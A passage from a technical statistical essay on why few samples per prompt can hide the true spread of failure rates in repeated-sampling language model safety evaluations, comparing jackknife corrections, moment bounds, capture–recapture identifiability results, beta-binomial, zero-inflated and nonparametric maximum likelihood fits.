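With 40 samples, the raw share is nearly right, and the jackknife correction makes it worse. The jackknife assumes that bias shrinks in proportion to 1/T, but here the bias is (1 − p)ᵀ, which shrinks exponentially. Halving the samples from 40 to 20 raises the bias from 1.5% to 12.2%, which is about eight times as large instead of twice, so the jackknife subtracts far too much.

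Cancelling another order of bias doesn't solve this. With 12 samples and a true rate of 10%, a third-order jackknife that also uses thirds of the record estimates the share at −9%, while the half-panel version gives 3% and the raw share is 28%.

In the example of 1,000 identical prompts, no prompt has a true rate of zero or above 15%. With five samples per prompt, the raw rates put 59% of the prompts at zero and 41% above 15%, because five samples cannot give a rate in between. The correction changes these shares to 41% at zero and 59% above 15%, which improves the first estimate and worsens the second by the same amount. The jackknife does better on the average chance of at least one failure in 20 uses, which is a smooth function of the true rate. It raises that estimate from 41% to 58%, though the true value is 88%.

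Real prompts have many different failure rates, and the error depends on how many are close to, but not exactly, zero. Units with a true rate of exactly zero always count as 1, so they cause no error. If the true rates are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the raw share with no failures is 1/(T + 1). This bias is close to 1/T, so the jackknife works well, reducing it from 9.1% to 1.5% when T = 10.

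Safety data look different because many true rates are close to zero. A beta distribution can describe this if its first parameter, a, is below 1. The share of units with no failures then shrinks roughly in proportion to T^(−a), where T is the number of samples per unit. Halving T multiplies this share by only 2ᵃ, so the jackknife leaves a fraction 2 − 2ᵃ of the error, which is 59% for a = 0.5 and 93% for a = 0.1. With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and 150 samples per unit, the raw share is 57% and the jackknife reduces it to 53%, although no unit has a true rate of exactly zero.

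Published counts show that the jackknife would have corrected too little on a real benchmark. When Broadwater and Broadwater took five samples from the model Qwen 2.5 7B for each of 5,694 prompts, 4,923 prompts (86.5%) had no failures and 771 had at least one. Each prompt with failures can lower the corrected count by at most half a prompt, so the corrected share must be at least 79.7%, whatever the order of the failures. But in the separate run of 150 samples per prompt, only 4,140 prompts (72.7%) had no failures, so the true share that never fail can be no higher. For the second model, Gemma 3n E4B, the corrected share would be at least 97.8%, but only 94.9% of prompts had no failures in the longer run.

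Some of the prompts with no failures in 150 samples may have a true failure rate of exactly zero. The corrections assume that true rates have a smooth density, and a point mass at zero would violate that assumption. Some test settings make a point mass more likely. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* reports tests at temperature zero, where a model nearly always chooses its most likely next word. Repeated answers to a prompt then tend to be the same, so many true rates are probably at or very near 0 or 1.

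### Noise that vanishes near zero

When the true failure rate is near zero, failure counts violate two of Jochmans and Weidner's requirements. The first is a minimum noise variance. The second applies when the noise depends on the true value, and requires its standard deviation to change smoothly with that value, with bounded derivatives. For failure counts, the standard deviation is proportional to the square root of p(1 − p), which becomes infinitely steep as the true rate p approaches zero.

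They also assume that the errors have the same distribution for every unit after dividing each by its standard deviation. But for failure counts, the shape of the error distribution depends on the true rate. With five samples per prompt, the errors are symmetric at a true rate of 50%, while at a true rate of 1% the standardised error is −0.2 for 95% of prompts and more than 4 for the rest.

The consequences are easiest to see when the true rates follow a beta distribution with parameters a and b. Its density f(x) is proportional to x^(a−1)(1 − x)^(b−1). Jochmans and Weidner's formula for the leading bias in the share of units at or below x is 1/(2T) times the derivative of s²(x)f(x), where s²(x) is now x(1 − x). The product s²(x)f(x) is proportional to xᵃ(1 − x)ᵇ, and its derivative is f(x) × [a(1 − x) − bx]. With m = a/(a + b) for the mean rate, the bias is

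f(x)(a + b)(m − x)/(2T)

The raw rates overstate the share of units at or below x when x is below the mean, and understate it when x is above the mean. The bias is larger where the density is higher. If a is below 1, the density and the predicted bias both grow without limit as x approaches zero. The actual bias cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so the formula must be wrong when x is close enough to zero. The table compares the predicted and actual bias for a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, which gives a mean rate of 10%.

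| Threshold x | True share at or below x | Predicted bias, T = 5 | Actual bias, T = 5 | Predicted bias, T = 150 | Actual bias, T = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 39% | 391 points | 40 points | 13.0 points | 17.5 points |
| 0.1% | 49% | 49 points | 30 points | 1.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 1% | 62% | 5.6 points | 17 points | 0.2 points | 0.3 points |

With five samples, the prediction is wrong at every threshold in the table, too large at some and too small at others. With 150 samples, it is too small at 0.1% but roughly right at 1%. The formula comes from an expansion that assumes the errors are small compared with the distance over which the density changes. Near zero, that distance is about as large as the true rate p, so there is no reason to expect the expansion to work when the standard error of a raw rate exceeds p. This happens whenever p is below 1/(T + 1), which is 17% for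 five samples and 0.7% for 150.

Jochmans and Weidner's other two corrections, the kernel estimate of the bias and the added noise, both require an error variance for each unit. The usual estimate, r(1 − r)/(T − 1), is zero for a unit with no observed failures. In the example of 1,000 identical prompts, it is zero for 590 of them, although the true error variance is 0.018 for every prompt. The kernel correction gives those 590 prompts no weight, and the other correction adds no noise to them.

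In the 2019 version of their paper, Jochmans and Weidner tested a correction on binomial data. They drew true rates uniformly between 0 and 1 and simulated 50 units with five samples each and 100 units with ten. The corrected deciles were nearly unbiased, but uniform rates are an easy case. They follow a beta distribution with a = b = 1, for which the predicted bias is (½ − x)/T and never exceeds 1/(2T). Only 1% of such units have a true rate below 1%, compared with 62% in the table above.

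The result is also an average over many simulated datasets, but an evaluator has only one. The quantile correction picks a less extreme value from the raw data, so with five samples per unit, a corrected decile in any single dataset is still a multiple of 20%.

### The ratio of N to T

Okui and Yanagi require N²/T³ to approach zero for valid confidence intervals around a kernel density, where N is the number of prompts and T is the number of samples per prompt. With 5,694 prompts, this ratio is about 259,000 at five samples per prompt and 9.6 at 150. It falls to 1 at about 319 samples.

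The ratio is a guide, not a cutoff. It reflects the size of the bias relative to the estimate's random error, which grows as N shrinks. Testing ten prompts instead of 5,694, with five samples each, would lower the ratio to 0.8. But if all ten had a true failure rate of 10%, the jackknife would still put 41% of them at zero on average. The corrected variance is almost unbiased for 5,694 prompts with only two samples each, even though the ratio is about 4 million.

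## Theory for few samples: what T outcomes per unit can and cannot reveal

Two samples per unit are enough to estimate the variance with almost no bias because the variance depends only on the averages of p and p² over units. The average of pʲ, written E[pʲ], is the j-th moment of the rate distribution. With T samples per unit, an evaluator can estimate the first T moments. Testing more units improves those estimates but provides no other information about the distribution.

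### The first T moments

In a binomial mixture, each unit draws a true rate p from the rate distribution and then fails X times in T independent samples. The expected share of units with exactly x failures is

Pr(X = x) = C(T, x) × E[pˣ(1 − p)^(T−x)]

where C(T, x) is the number of ways to choose x samples out of T. Multiplying out the brackets leaves only powers of p up to the T-th. For T = 2, the three shares are:

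- Pr(X = 0) = 1 − 2E[p] + E[p²]
- Pr(X = 1) = 2E[p] − 2E[p²]
- Pr(X = 2) = E[p²]

Two rate distributions with the same E[p] and E[p²] therefore produce the same distribution of counts, whatever their shapes. The equations can also be solved for the moments, given the shares. For any T, the T + 1 shares add up to 1, so only T of them are free, and these correspond exactly to the first T moments.

Tian and colleagues estimate the j-th moment by averaging this quantity over units:

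X(X − 1)…(X − j + 1) / [T(T − 1)…(T − j + 1)]

The estimate of pʲ is the share of all groups of j samples from the unit in which every sample is a failure. Each group consists entirely of failures with probability pʲ, so the estimate is unbiased. For j = 2 it becomes X(X − 1)/(T(T − 1)), which equals r² − r(1 − r)/(T − 1), the earlier correction for the variance in another form. For j = 3 it improves on the jackknife because it is never negative, whereas the jackknife estimate could be negative on average.

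When j is large, the estimate of the jth moment depends on very few units, because only units with at least j failures contribute. If 1,000 prompts all have a true failure rate of 10%, the expected number that fail five times out of five is 0.01, so the estimated fifth moment is almost always zero.

The chance of at least one failure in k uses, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, involves powers of p up to the k-th. An evaluator can therefore estimate its average across units without bias when k is at most T. For larger k, the average also depends on moments of p above the T-th, which the counts do not determine.

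### Two populations with the same counts

Suppose that in population A, half the prompts never fail and the other half fail 20% of the time. In population B, 80% of prompts fail 5% of the time and 20% fail 30% of the time. Both populations have E[p] = 0.1 and E[p²] = 0.02, so with two samples per prompt, both give zero, one and two failures with probabilities 0.82, 0.16 and 0.02. An evaluator who takes two samples per prompt therefore cannot tell the populations apart, however many prompts they test.

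| Quantity | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true rates | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Share that never fail | 50% | 0% |
| Share with a true rate above 15% | 50% | 20% |
| At least one failure in 2 uses | 18% | 18% |
| At least one failure in 5 uses | 34% | 35% |
| At least one failure in 20 uses | 49% | 71% |
| At least one failure in 100 uses | 50% | 99.5% |

The two populations have almost the same risk of failure over five uses but very different risks over 100. In A, the prompts that can fail do so early and the rest never fail, while in B nearly every prompt eventually fails.

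A third sample per prompt would separate A from B in principle, because the share of prompts that fail all three times is 0.40% in A and 0.55% in B. But among 1,000 prompts this means about four against five or six, a difference that chance could easily produce. If the evaluator knew the exact shares for three samples, A would be the only distribution that fits them. The average of p(p − 0.2)², which depends only on the first three moments, is zero in A, and it can be zero only if every true rate is 0 or 20%. Exact shares can identify a distribution in this way only if it is concentrated on a few values. A smooth distribution always shares its first T moments with other distributions.

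### Rates of zero and rates near zero

No finite test can distinguish a true failure rate of exactly zero from a sufficiently small one. This is harmless if nobody will use the prompt often enough for the small rate to matter, but the comparison of A and B shows that true rates as high as 5% can also be mistaken for zero.

Ecologists face this problem in capture–recapture studies, in which they trap and mark animals on T occasions to estimate the size of the whole population. The animals are the units, and a capture is the outcome. Ecologists have to infer how many animals they never caught from how often they caught the others. Link (2003), in *Nonidentifiability of population size from capture-recapture data with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that reasonable models can predict essentially the same captures from populations of very different sizes, so even very large samples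 can't show which model is right.

An evaluator has an easier task than an ecologist, because the evaluator knows how many prompts had no failures. But the evaluator still has to estimate how many of those prompts could fail, and the data leave that number ambiguous in the same way. *Individual heterogeneity and identifiability in capture–recapture models* (Link, 2004) includes an example with T = 5 and two models of the capture rates. One is a beta distribution with a = 0.25 and b = 1.13. The other is a logit-normal distribution, in which the log of the odds p/(1 − p) is normal. Among animals caught at least once, the two models predict almost identical shares caught once, twice and so on. But for every 100 animals caught, the logit-normal model implies that 83 were never caught, and the beta model implies 156.

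Adding a point mass of 28% at zero to the logit-normal population makes the zero counts match as well. With five samples per prompt, a benchmark in which 28% of prompts never fail would therefore give nearly the same results as one in which every prompt can fail. An evaluator who fits a beta distribution would conclude that every prompt can fail, while one who fits a logit-normal distribution with a point mass at zero would conclude that more than a quarter never do.

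In another of Link's examples, 1/15 of units have a true rate of zero and the rest have rates spread uniformly between 0 and 1. For any number of samples up to nine, this mixture produces exactly the same distribution of counts as a certain smooth density with no point mass. Ruling out very low rates does not remove the problem. With six capture occasions and at least a 5% chance of catching each animal at least once, Link found two distributions that predict identical data on the captured animals but different numbers of uncaught animals, 22 and 15 per 100 caught.

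Restricting the distribution to a given family gives a unique answer under conditions that Holzmann, Munk and Zucchini (2006) worked out in *On Identifiability in Capture–Recapture Models*. Link's reply, as Mao (2008) recounts in *On the Nonidentifiability of Population Sizes*, was that the ambiguity arises between families. An ecologist who assumes a beta distribution gets one answer, but the data could not single out that answer without the assumption. Farcomeni and Tardella (2012), in *Identifiability and inferential issues in capture-recapture experiments with heterogeneous detection probabilities*, showed that when no shape is assumed, a standard estimate of the undetected share converges to the highest lower bound that the data can support. For failure rates, the corresponding figure is an upper bound on the share of units that never fail.

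### From moments to bounds

Even if the counts do not determine a quantity, they may still limit its range. To find the limits, an analyst can set up a fine grid of possible true rates, such as 0% to 100% in steps of 0.1%, with the share of units at each rate as an unknown. These shares must be non-negative, add up to 1 and reproduce the observed count distribution. The share of units above a threshold and the average risk over k uses are both weighted sums of these unknowns, so linear programming can find the smallest and largest values of each that the constraints allow.

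Among populations with the same moments as A and B, the share of units that never fail ranges from 0% to 50%, with the upper limit given by 1 − E[p]²/E[p²]. The share with a true failure rate of at least 15% ranges from 0.6% to 63%, and the average chance of at least one failure in 100 uses ranges from 50% to 99.99%. Population A is the most reassuring population consistent with the data, and B is close to the most alarming.

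More samples narrow these ranges, but sometimes slowly. The table gives the limits when the true rates follow the beta distribution with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, as in the earlier examples, and the number of prompts is unlimited.

| Quantity | True value | Possible range, T = 5 | Possible range, T = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share that never fail | 0% | 0% to 72% | 0% to 37% |
| At least one failure in 100 uses | 41% | 28% to 74% | 41% exactly |

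With 150 samples per prompt, the evaluator knows the risk over 100 uses exactly, because 100 is less than 150. But the same data are consistent with more than a third of the prompts never failing, although every prompt can fail.

Kline and Walters (2020), in *Reasonable Doubt*, applied linear programming to data from experiments in which researchers had sent fictitious résumés to real job openings. Each job is a unit, and a callback is the outcome. Each job has two callback rates, one for each group of applicants, and Kline and Walters define discrimination as a difference between the two. They treat callbacks as independent given these rates, and their tests found no clear evidence against this assumption.

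| Experiment | Jobs | Applications per job | Smallest share of jobs that discriminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston and Chicago, by race | 1,112 | 4 | 13% |
| US college graduates, by race | 2,305 | 4 | 17% (against black applicants) |
| Mexico City, by sex | 802 | 8 | 28% |

In Boston and Chicago, each job received two applications with distinctively white names and two with distinctively black names. Two applications per group are enough to estimate the variance across jobs of the gap between white and black callback rates. The gap averaged 3.1 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points across jobs. Higher moments from the other two experiments suggest that discrimination is slight at most jobs and heavy at a few.

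These are only lower bounds on the share of jobs that discriminate, because some of the remaining jobs may discriminate too little for a few applications to show it. The bounds also have sampling error, because they are calculated from estimated moments. For the US graduates, the calculation at first implied that at least 36% of jobs had unequal rates, including 15% that favoured black applicants. The 15% may be due to chance (p = 0.12), so Kline and Walters rely on the 17% in the table, which counts only discrimination against black applicants.

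Knowing about the whole population also helps to judge individual jobs. Among graduate jobs that called back both of two white applicants and neither of two black ones, at least 85% discriminate. In the Mexico City data, a simple formula that uses only jobs with exactly one callback implies that at least 3% of those jobs discriminate. Linear programming, which uses all the jobs, raises this lower bound to 90%.

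Even so, four applications are rarely enough to show that a particular job discriminates. Kline and Walters fitted a model in which some jobs discriminate heavily and the rest not at all, then simulated a regulator who investigates only jobs that are at least 80% likely to discriminate. With four applications per job, this regulator catches almost none of the discriminating jobs. With ten, the regulator catches about 7.5% of them and wrongly investigates fewer than 0.2% of the others.

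### The best possible accuracy

Theorists usually measure the error in an estimated rate distribution by its earth mover's distance from the true one. This is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves along the line from 0 to 1. It also equals the area between the two cumulative distribution functions. For 1,000 prompts, each with a true rate of 10% and five samples, the distribution of raw rates is on average 0.118 from the true distribution. Populations A and B are 0.09 apart.

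Raw rates have a worst-case error of order 1/√T, however many units there are. Tian and colleagues reduced this to order 1/T by finding a distribution whose first T moments are close to the estimated ones. They also proved that, for any method and any number of units N, the expected error exceeds 1/(4T) for some rate distribution. The proof uses two distributions that have the same first T moments but are more than 1/(2T) apart. Both give the same distribution of counts, so no method can be close to both.

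Matching moments works only while T is at most of order log N, because higher moments become too noisy. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (2019) that maximum likelihood also achieves an error of order 1/T in this range. For larger T, up to about N^(2/9), its error is of order 1/√(T log N), which they showed to be the best possible rate. They conjecture that this result holds for T up to about N^(2/3).

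An evaluator who assumes a smooth density can do better. Lee and Kennedy (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Learning Smooth Populations of Parameters*, derived the best possible error in estimating the density at a single point. This error depends on a smoothness parameter s, roughly the number of derivatives the density has. The table shows both sets of rates, without constants.

| Samples per unit | Whole distribution, earth mover's distance | Density at one point, s = 2 |
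|---|---|---|
| Up to log N | 1/T | 1/T² |
| Above log N | 1/√(T log N) | 1/[T(1 + log(N/T^2.5))] |
| Long records | 1/√N, once T exceeds N/log N | N^(−2/5), once T exceeds N^(2/5) |

For 5,694 prompts, log N is 8.6, N^(2/5) is 32 and N/log N is 658. Five samples per prompt therefore fall in the top row, where more prompts do not help in the worst case. With 150 samples per prompt, estimates of the whole distribution are still in the middle row, but estimates of the density are in the bottom row, where the convergence rate is the best possible even for an evaluator who could observe the true rates directly. Okui and Yanagi's condition for convergence, N²/T⁵ → 0, has the same N^(2/5) threshold, so their kernel method starts to work at about the point where having few samples per prompt stops being the main obstacle.

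Smoothness alone does not make the answer unique. Adding 2P₆(2p − 1) to a uniform density gives another valid smooth density. P₆ is the sixth Legendre polynomial, and P₆(2p − 1) is a wavy curve whose product with any polynomial of degree five or less averages zero between 0 and 1. So with five samples per prompt, both densities give every failure count from 0 to 5 with probability 1/6. But at a true failure rate of 10%, the uniform density is 1 and the other is 0.22. Lee and Kennedy's proof for short records uses wavy curves of this kind.

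For T = 5, Tian and colleagues' lower limit on the error, 1/(4T), is 0.05. Their upper limit is much weaker, at π/T plus a term that grows like 3ᵀ and shrinks like 1/√N. With five samples from each of 5,694 prompts, that term is 64, which makes the limit uninformative because the error cannot exceed 1. Getting the term below 0.1 would take more than two billion prompts. Their method did far better than this limit on airline data. They took 25,156 flights with at least 50 records each, treated each flight's share of late departures across all its records as its true rate, and tried to recover the distribution of those rates from a few records per flight. With six or ten records per flight, the estimate closely matched the full data.

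An error of five percentage points is large for a safety evaluation. If the average failure rate is 3%, an analyst who declares every prompt perfectly safe has an earth mover's error of only 0.03, because the distance from any rate distribution to a spike at zero is its mean. The worst cases in these theorems spread their rates across the whole range from 0 to 1, so the absolute errors are smaller when all the rates are low, but the relative errors need not be smaller. Vinayak and colleagues use pairs of distributions on any interval that share their first T moments and differ by at least the width of the interval divided by 2T. If all rates are below 10% and T = 5, the two distributions differ by at least one percentage point.

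Small distances can also correspond to large differences in long-run risk. Near p = 0, the chance of a failure in k uses rises k times as fast as p. An error of one percentage point in estimating the true rates can therefore change the risk over 100 uses from 0% to 63%.

Testing whether the true rates differ at all is much easier. Kania, Wasserman and Balakrishnan (2025), in *Testing Random Effects for Binomial Data*, show that testing whether the rates follow an arbitrary given distribution is about as hard as estimating the distribution. But two samples per unit are enough to test whether all units have the same rate, as in the example of the fair coins. With 5,694 prompts, five samples each and a common rate of 10%, their formula gives a smallest detectable departure of about 1.5 percentage points, leaving out a constant. Tian and colleagues asked whether litters of puppies differ in the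 chance that a puppy is male, using Norwegian Kennel Club records of about 8,000 litters. The first two moments were 0.497 and 0.249, close to the ½ and ¼ that would result if every puppy had an even chance of being male.

### Changes between two versions

A developer who wants to know how many prompts became safer and how many became more dangerous after a model update must test the same prompts on both versions and keep the results paired. Comparing only the distributions of rates before and after the update can miss these changes. *Optimal Estimation of Change in a Population of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and Kakade, 2019) gives an example in which half the units have a true rate of 25% and half have 75%, and an event then swaps the two groups' rates. Every unit's rate changes by 50 percentage points, but the distribution stays the same.

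Let X be a prompt's failures in T samples from the old version and Y its failures in T samples from the new one, with true rates p and q. The average of (Y − X)/T is an unbiased estimate of the average change. Squaring the observed changes does not give an unbiased estimate of the average squared change, because noise adds [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)]/T for each prompt. If every prompt has a true rate of 10% on both versions and T = 5, the squared changes average 0.036. This looks like a typical change of 19 percentage points, when nothing has changed. The remedy is the same as for the variance. The average of

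X(X − 1)/(T(T − 1)) + Y(Y − 1)/(T(T − 1)) − 2XY/T²

is an unbiased estimate of the average of (q − p)², and it requires only two samples from each version.

The average size of the change, |q − p|, is much harder to estimate because |q − p| has a sharp corner where p and q are equal, which low-degree polynomials approximate poorly. Vinayak and colleagues prove that the best possible error is of order 1/T when T is below order log N, and 1/√(T log N) for larger T up to about N^(1/8). These are the same rates as for the full joint distribution of p and q, so in the worst case the average is as hard to estimate as the whole distribution. Their method estimates the joint distribution by maximum likelihood and then calculates the changes from it.

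They tested it in simulations with a million units, and its error fell as T increased from 2 to 100. It can also detect changes that standard paired tests miss. The sign test and Wilcoxon's signed-rank test are designed to detect a shift in one direction, so they miss an update that makes some prompts safer and others more dangerous to the same extent. To decide whether the estimated size of a change is larger than noise alone would produce, Vinayak and colleagues compare it with estimates from simulated data in which no rate has changed.

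## Methods built for few samples: fitting the distribution of true rates directly

The jackknife starts from the raw rates and is meant to remove their bias. Other methods fit a distribution of true rates directly to the failure counts, without treating the raw rates as the true ones. They start with a candidate distribution, calculate what share of prompts should then show 0, 1, 2 or more failures, and adjust the distribution until these predictions match the observed counts. Because the predictions include sampling noise, these methods do not need T to be large.

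The approach comes from psychological testing. In the 1960s Frederic Lord studied people who had each taken only a short test. As Vinayak and colleagues describe the problem, each person has an unknown probability of answering a question correctly, and the aim is to estimate how these probabilities vary, for instance whether their distribution has more than one peak. Classical test theory assumes only that errors average zero and are unrelated to true scores. Lord's approach, which he called a strong true-score theory, also assumes that the errors have a specific, roughly binomial form. This makes it possible to estimate the distribution of true scores from the distribution of observed scores.

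Suppose an evaluator takes five samples from each of 1,000 prompts and finds:

| Failures in 5 samples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of prompts | 790 | 81 | 45 | 33 | 27 | 24 |

These are the rounded expected counts when the true rates follow the beta distribution with a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 from the earlier examples. The evaluator does not know the distribution and has only the six counts.

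### The beta-binomial model

The simplest assumption is that the rate distribution is some beta distribution. Averaging the binomial probabilities over it gives

Pr(X = x) = C(T, x) × B(a + x, b + T − x) / B(a, b)

where B is the beta function, the constant that makes a beta density integrate to 1. Only a and b are unknown.

They can be found from two moments. If m is the mean of the raw rates and v is their variance after the noise correction, then

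a + b = m(1 − m)/v − 1 and a = m(a + b)

Here m is 0.1 and v is 0.045, so a + b = 1 and a = 0.1, as it should be. The formula gives no valid a and b if v is negative, which happens often when the true rates barely differ. Maximum likelihood avoids this problem. It searches for the a and b that maximize the sum of log Pr(X = x) over all prompts. If the counts vary less than the binomial distribution predicts, a + b grows without limit and the fitted distribution narrows to a single rate.

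In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) fit the model this way to repeated attempts at getting a language model to answer harmful requests. They warn against fitting a beta distribution to the raw rates, which treats those rates as free of noise. In the example, the raw variance of 0.054 would give a = 0.067 and b = 0.6, and the estimated chance of at least one failure in 100 uses would be 33% instead of the true 41%. If all prompts had the same true rate, fitting the raw rates would give a + b = T − 1 on average, so with five samples the rates would always appear widely spread.

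Feng and colleagues tested the likelihood fit on simulated data from 159 prompts, with failure rates drawn from a beta distribution with a = 0.4 and b = 4. Ten samples per prompt gave much more precise estimates than five, and 50 were almost as good as 1,000. With five samples, about 113 of the 159 prompts would show no failures, so most of the information about the distribution's shape comes from the other 46. The variance of the estimates is inversely proportional to the number of prompts. Because the simulated rates followed a beta distribution, as the fit assumes, this test measures only random error and not the error that arises when that assumption is wrong.

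The assumption matters most for rates between zero and 1/T, where a prompt will usually show no failures. Near zero, a beta density is proportional to p^(a−1), so the share of prompts with true rates below x is proportional to xᵃ. With a = 0.1, reducing x tenfold lowers that share by only 21%. The data provide little evidence about whether this pattern holds at rates of one in a thousand or one in a million, and the model extrapolates to those rates from the prompts that failed.

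The same pattern determines the long-run risk. Feng and colleagues show that for large k the share of units with no failure in k uses is close to

k^(−a) × Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. They also offer a version that relies less on the beta assumption. It starts from the observed share of units with no failures in T samples and multiplies it by (T/k)ᵃ. In the example this gives 0.79 × (5/100)^0.1, or 59%, and hence a 41% risk over 100 uses. The observed share now fixes the level of the curve, but its slope still depends on a.

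### Adding a point mass at zero

A beta distribution gives every prompt some chance of failing. If the evaluator suspects that some prompts never fail, a zero-inflated model adds a share π of units whose true rate is exactly zero:

Pr(X = 0) = π + (1 − π) × B(a, b + T)/B(a, b)

The probability of each nonzero failure count is its beta-binomial probability multiplied by 1 − π. Maximum likelihood estimates π, a and b together.

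The result can be very uncertain. A model with π = 53%, and with a = 0.3 and b = 1.1 for the remaining prompts, predicts 790, 76, 48, 36, 28 and 22 prompts with zero to five failures, almost what the evaluator saw. Its log-likelihood is only 0.5 below the true model's, and a standard 95% interval for π would normally include every value whose log-likelihood is within 1.9 of the maximum. The evaluator would need roughly 4,000 prompts to exclude this particular alternative.

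More prompts improve the estimate of π only if the beta distribution has the right shape for the prompts that can fail. As Link's capture–recapture examples showed, a different shape would lead to a different estimate. A zero-inflated model assumes both a spike at zero and a particular curve between zero and 1/T, and it has to divide the prompts with no observed failures between them. We can therefore use π to estimate how many prompts never fail only if we already accept the assumed curve.

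### Nonparametric maximum likelihood

The shape can also be left entirely open. Nonparametric maximum likelihood looks for the best distribution among all distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. A simple algorithm does this:

1. Choose a fine grid of possible rates, as for the linear programming bounds, and give each the same weight.
2. For each prompt, calculate how probable its failure count is at each rate, multiply by that rate's weight, and rescale the results to add up to 1. They are the probabilities that the prompt has each of these rates.
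3. Average these probabilities over all prompts. The averages are the new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the likelihood stops rising.

As an example of step 2, suppose the grid has only two rates, 2% and 18%, with equal weights. A prompt passes all five samples with probability 0.904 at the first rate and 0.371 at the second. The algorithm therefore splits a prompt with no failures between the two, assigning 71% of it to the 2% rate and 29% to the 18% rate. For a prompt with one failure, the split is 18% and 82%. No round of the algorithm can lower the likelihood.

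General optimisation software can also solve the problem, because the weights enter it in a simple way. *ebnm* (2021), a paper on a software package for data with normal errors, chooses weights on a dense grid, requiring only that they be non-negative and add up to 1. For failure counts, binomial probabilities replace the normal ones. Vinayak and colleagues point out that the method has nothing to tune. They therefore prefer it to matching moments separately in different parts of the range, which might be as accurate in theory but needs many arbitrary settings.

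The answer is nearly always a few spikes, even when the true distribution is smooth. The reason lies in the condition that tells the algorithm to stop. For any rate p, define

D(p) = Σ (observed share with x failures / predicted share) × Pr(x failures at rate p)

where the sum runs over x from 0 to T. If D(p) exceeds 1, moving a little weight to p raises the likelihood. At the maximum, then, D(p) is at most 1 everywhere, and it equals 1 wherever the distribution has any weight. But D is a polynomial of degree T. A polynomial of degree five that never rises above 1 can touch 1 at no more than three points between 0 and 1, unless it is constant. So with five samples per prompt, the best distribution has at most three spikes.

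Sampling error usually causes this. Suppose two tosses of each of many coins give two heads for 24% of the coins, two tails for 24%, and one of each for 52%. The average of p would be 0.5 and the average of p² would be 0.24, which implies a variance of −0.01, so no set of coins can produce these shares exactly. The likelihood is highest when every coin is fair, so the estimate is a single spike at ½. Vinayak and colleagues note that observed shares very often lie outside the possible range, and that maximum likelihood then picks the possible shares closest to them in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

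When the observed shares are possible, D is constant and the opposite problem arises. The predicted shares are still unique, but many rate distributions produce them. For the example of 1,000 prompts, one perfect fit (ignoring the rounding of the counts) puts 83% of prompts at a true rate of 1.2%, 13% at 38% and 5% at 86%. Another puts 72% at exactly zero, 19% at 17%, 8% at 67% and 1% at 100%. The two have very different implications:

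| Fitted distribution | Prompts that never fail | At least one failure in 100 uses | At least one failure in 10,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta (the truth) | 0% | 41% | 63% |
| Beta with a point mass at zero | 53% | 36% | 44% |
| Three spikes, the lowest at 1.2% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Four spikes, the lowest at zero | 72% | 28% | 28% |

Both spiky fits have exactly the same likelihood as the truth, and their 100-use risks are the two ends of the range given earlier for T = 5. The starting weights determine which of the many perfect fits the algorithm returns.

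Nonparametric maximum likelihood thus assumes nothing about rates between zero and 1/T. A spike at zero in its output is not evidence that some prompts never fail, nor is a gap after it evidence that no prompts have rates in between. The method is better suited to estimating quantities that the counts determine, such as the risk over k uses when k is at most T.

### Smoother estimates

*ebnm* describes the usual remedy of allowing only certain shapes of distribution. One of its options, for effects that can be positive or negative, requires a symmetric distribution with a single peak at zero and builds it from uniform distributions of different widths. The counterpart for failure rates is a density that never rises as p increases, which is a mixture of uniform distributions that all start at zero. This would rule out the three-spike fit above, but also a separate group of high-risk prompts,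 which an evaluator may particularly want to find.

Efron (2016), in *Empirical Bayes deconvolution estimates*, keeps the density smooth in another way, by restricting it to a modest family of smooth curves. Deconvolution means removing the effect of noise from a distribution, and empirical Bayes methods estimate a prior distribution from the data. Efron argues that completely flexible estimates converge discouragingly slowly in theory, but that a modest family of smooth curves can give useful results in samples of moderate size. He emphasizes parametric models but also acknowledges the nonparametric alternatives, which go back to Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1956).

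In Efron's method, the logarithm of the density is a weighted sum of a few fixed smooth curves:

g(p) = exp[α₁Q₁(p) + … + α₅Q₅(p) − c]

The curves Q are natural splines, which are cubic pieces joined smoothly. Five of them is a common choice. The constant c makes the density add up to 1 over the grid. The exponential ensures that it is never negative. The method then chooses the coefficients α that maximise

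log-likelihood − c₀ × √(α₁² + … + α₅²)

The last term is the penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero, where the density would be flat. A common value for c₀ is 1. The log-likelihood grows with the number of prompts, N, but the penalty does not, so the penalty has less influence as N increases. However, some changes to the curve hardly affect the predicted counts, and for these the penalty can still determine the estimate no matter how large N is.

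The R package *deconvolveR*, by Narasimhan and Efron, does this calculation. It includes a dataset of 844 surgery patients (RDocumentation, *deconvolveR*, 2020). Surgeons removed different numbers of lymph nodes from different patients, and the outcome is how many of each patient's nodes were malignant. The method can handle unequal numbers of samples because each unit's binomial probability uses its own T. The beta-binomial fit can handle them too.

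Assuming a smooth distribution helps when the true one is smooth. *ebnm* cites examples in which deconvolveR came closer to the true distribution, in earth mover's distance, than nonparametric maximum likelihood did. Koenker (2017), in *Bayesian deconvolution*, found that blurring the spikes in the maximum likelihood estimate with a kernel appears to do about as well as Efron's method in such cases. But *A deconvolution path for mixtures* (2015) warns that a spline basis may adapt poorly to local features. Failure rates probably have such a feature, since many cluster near zero and the rest spread thinly over a wide range.

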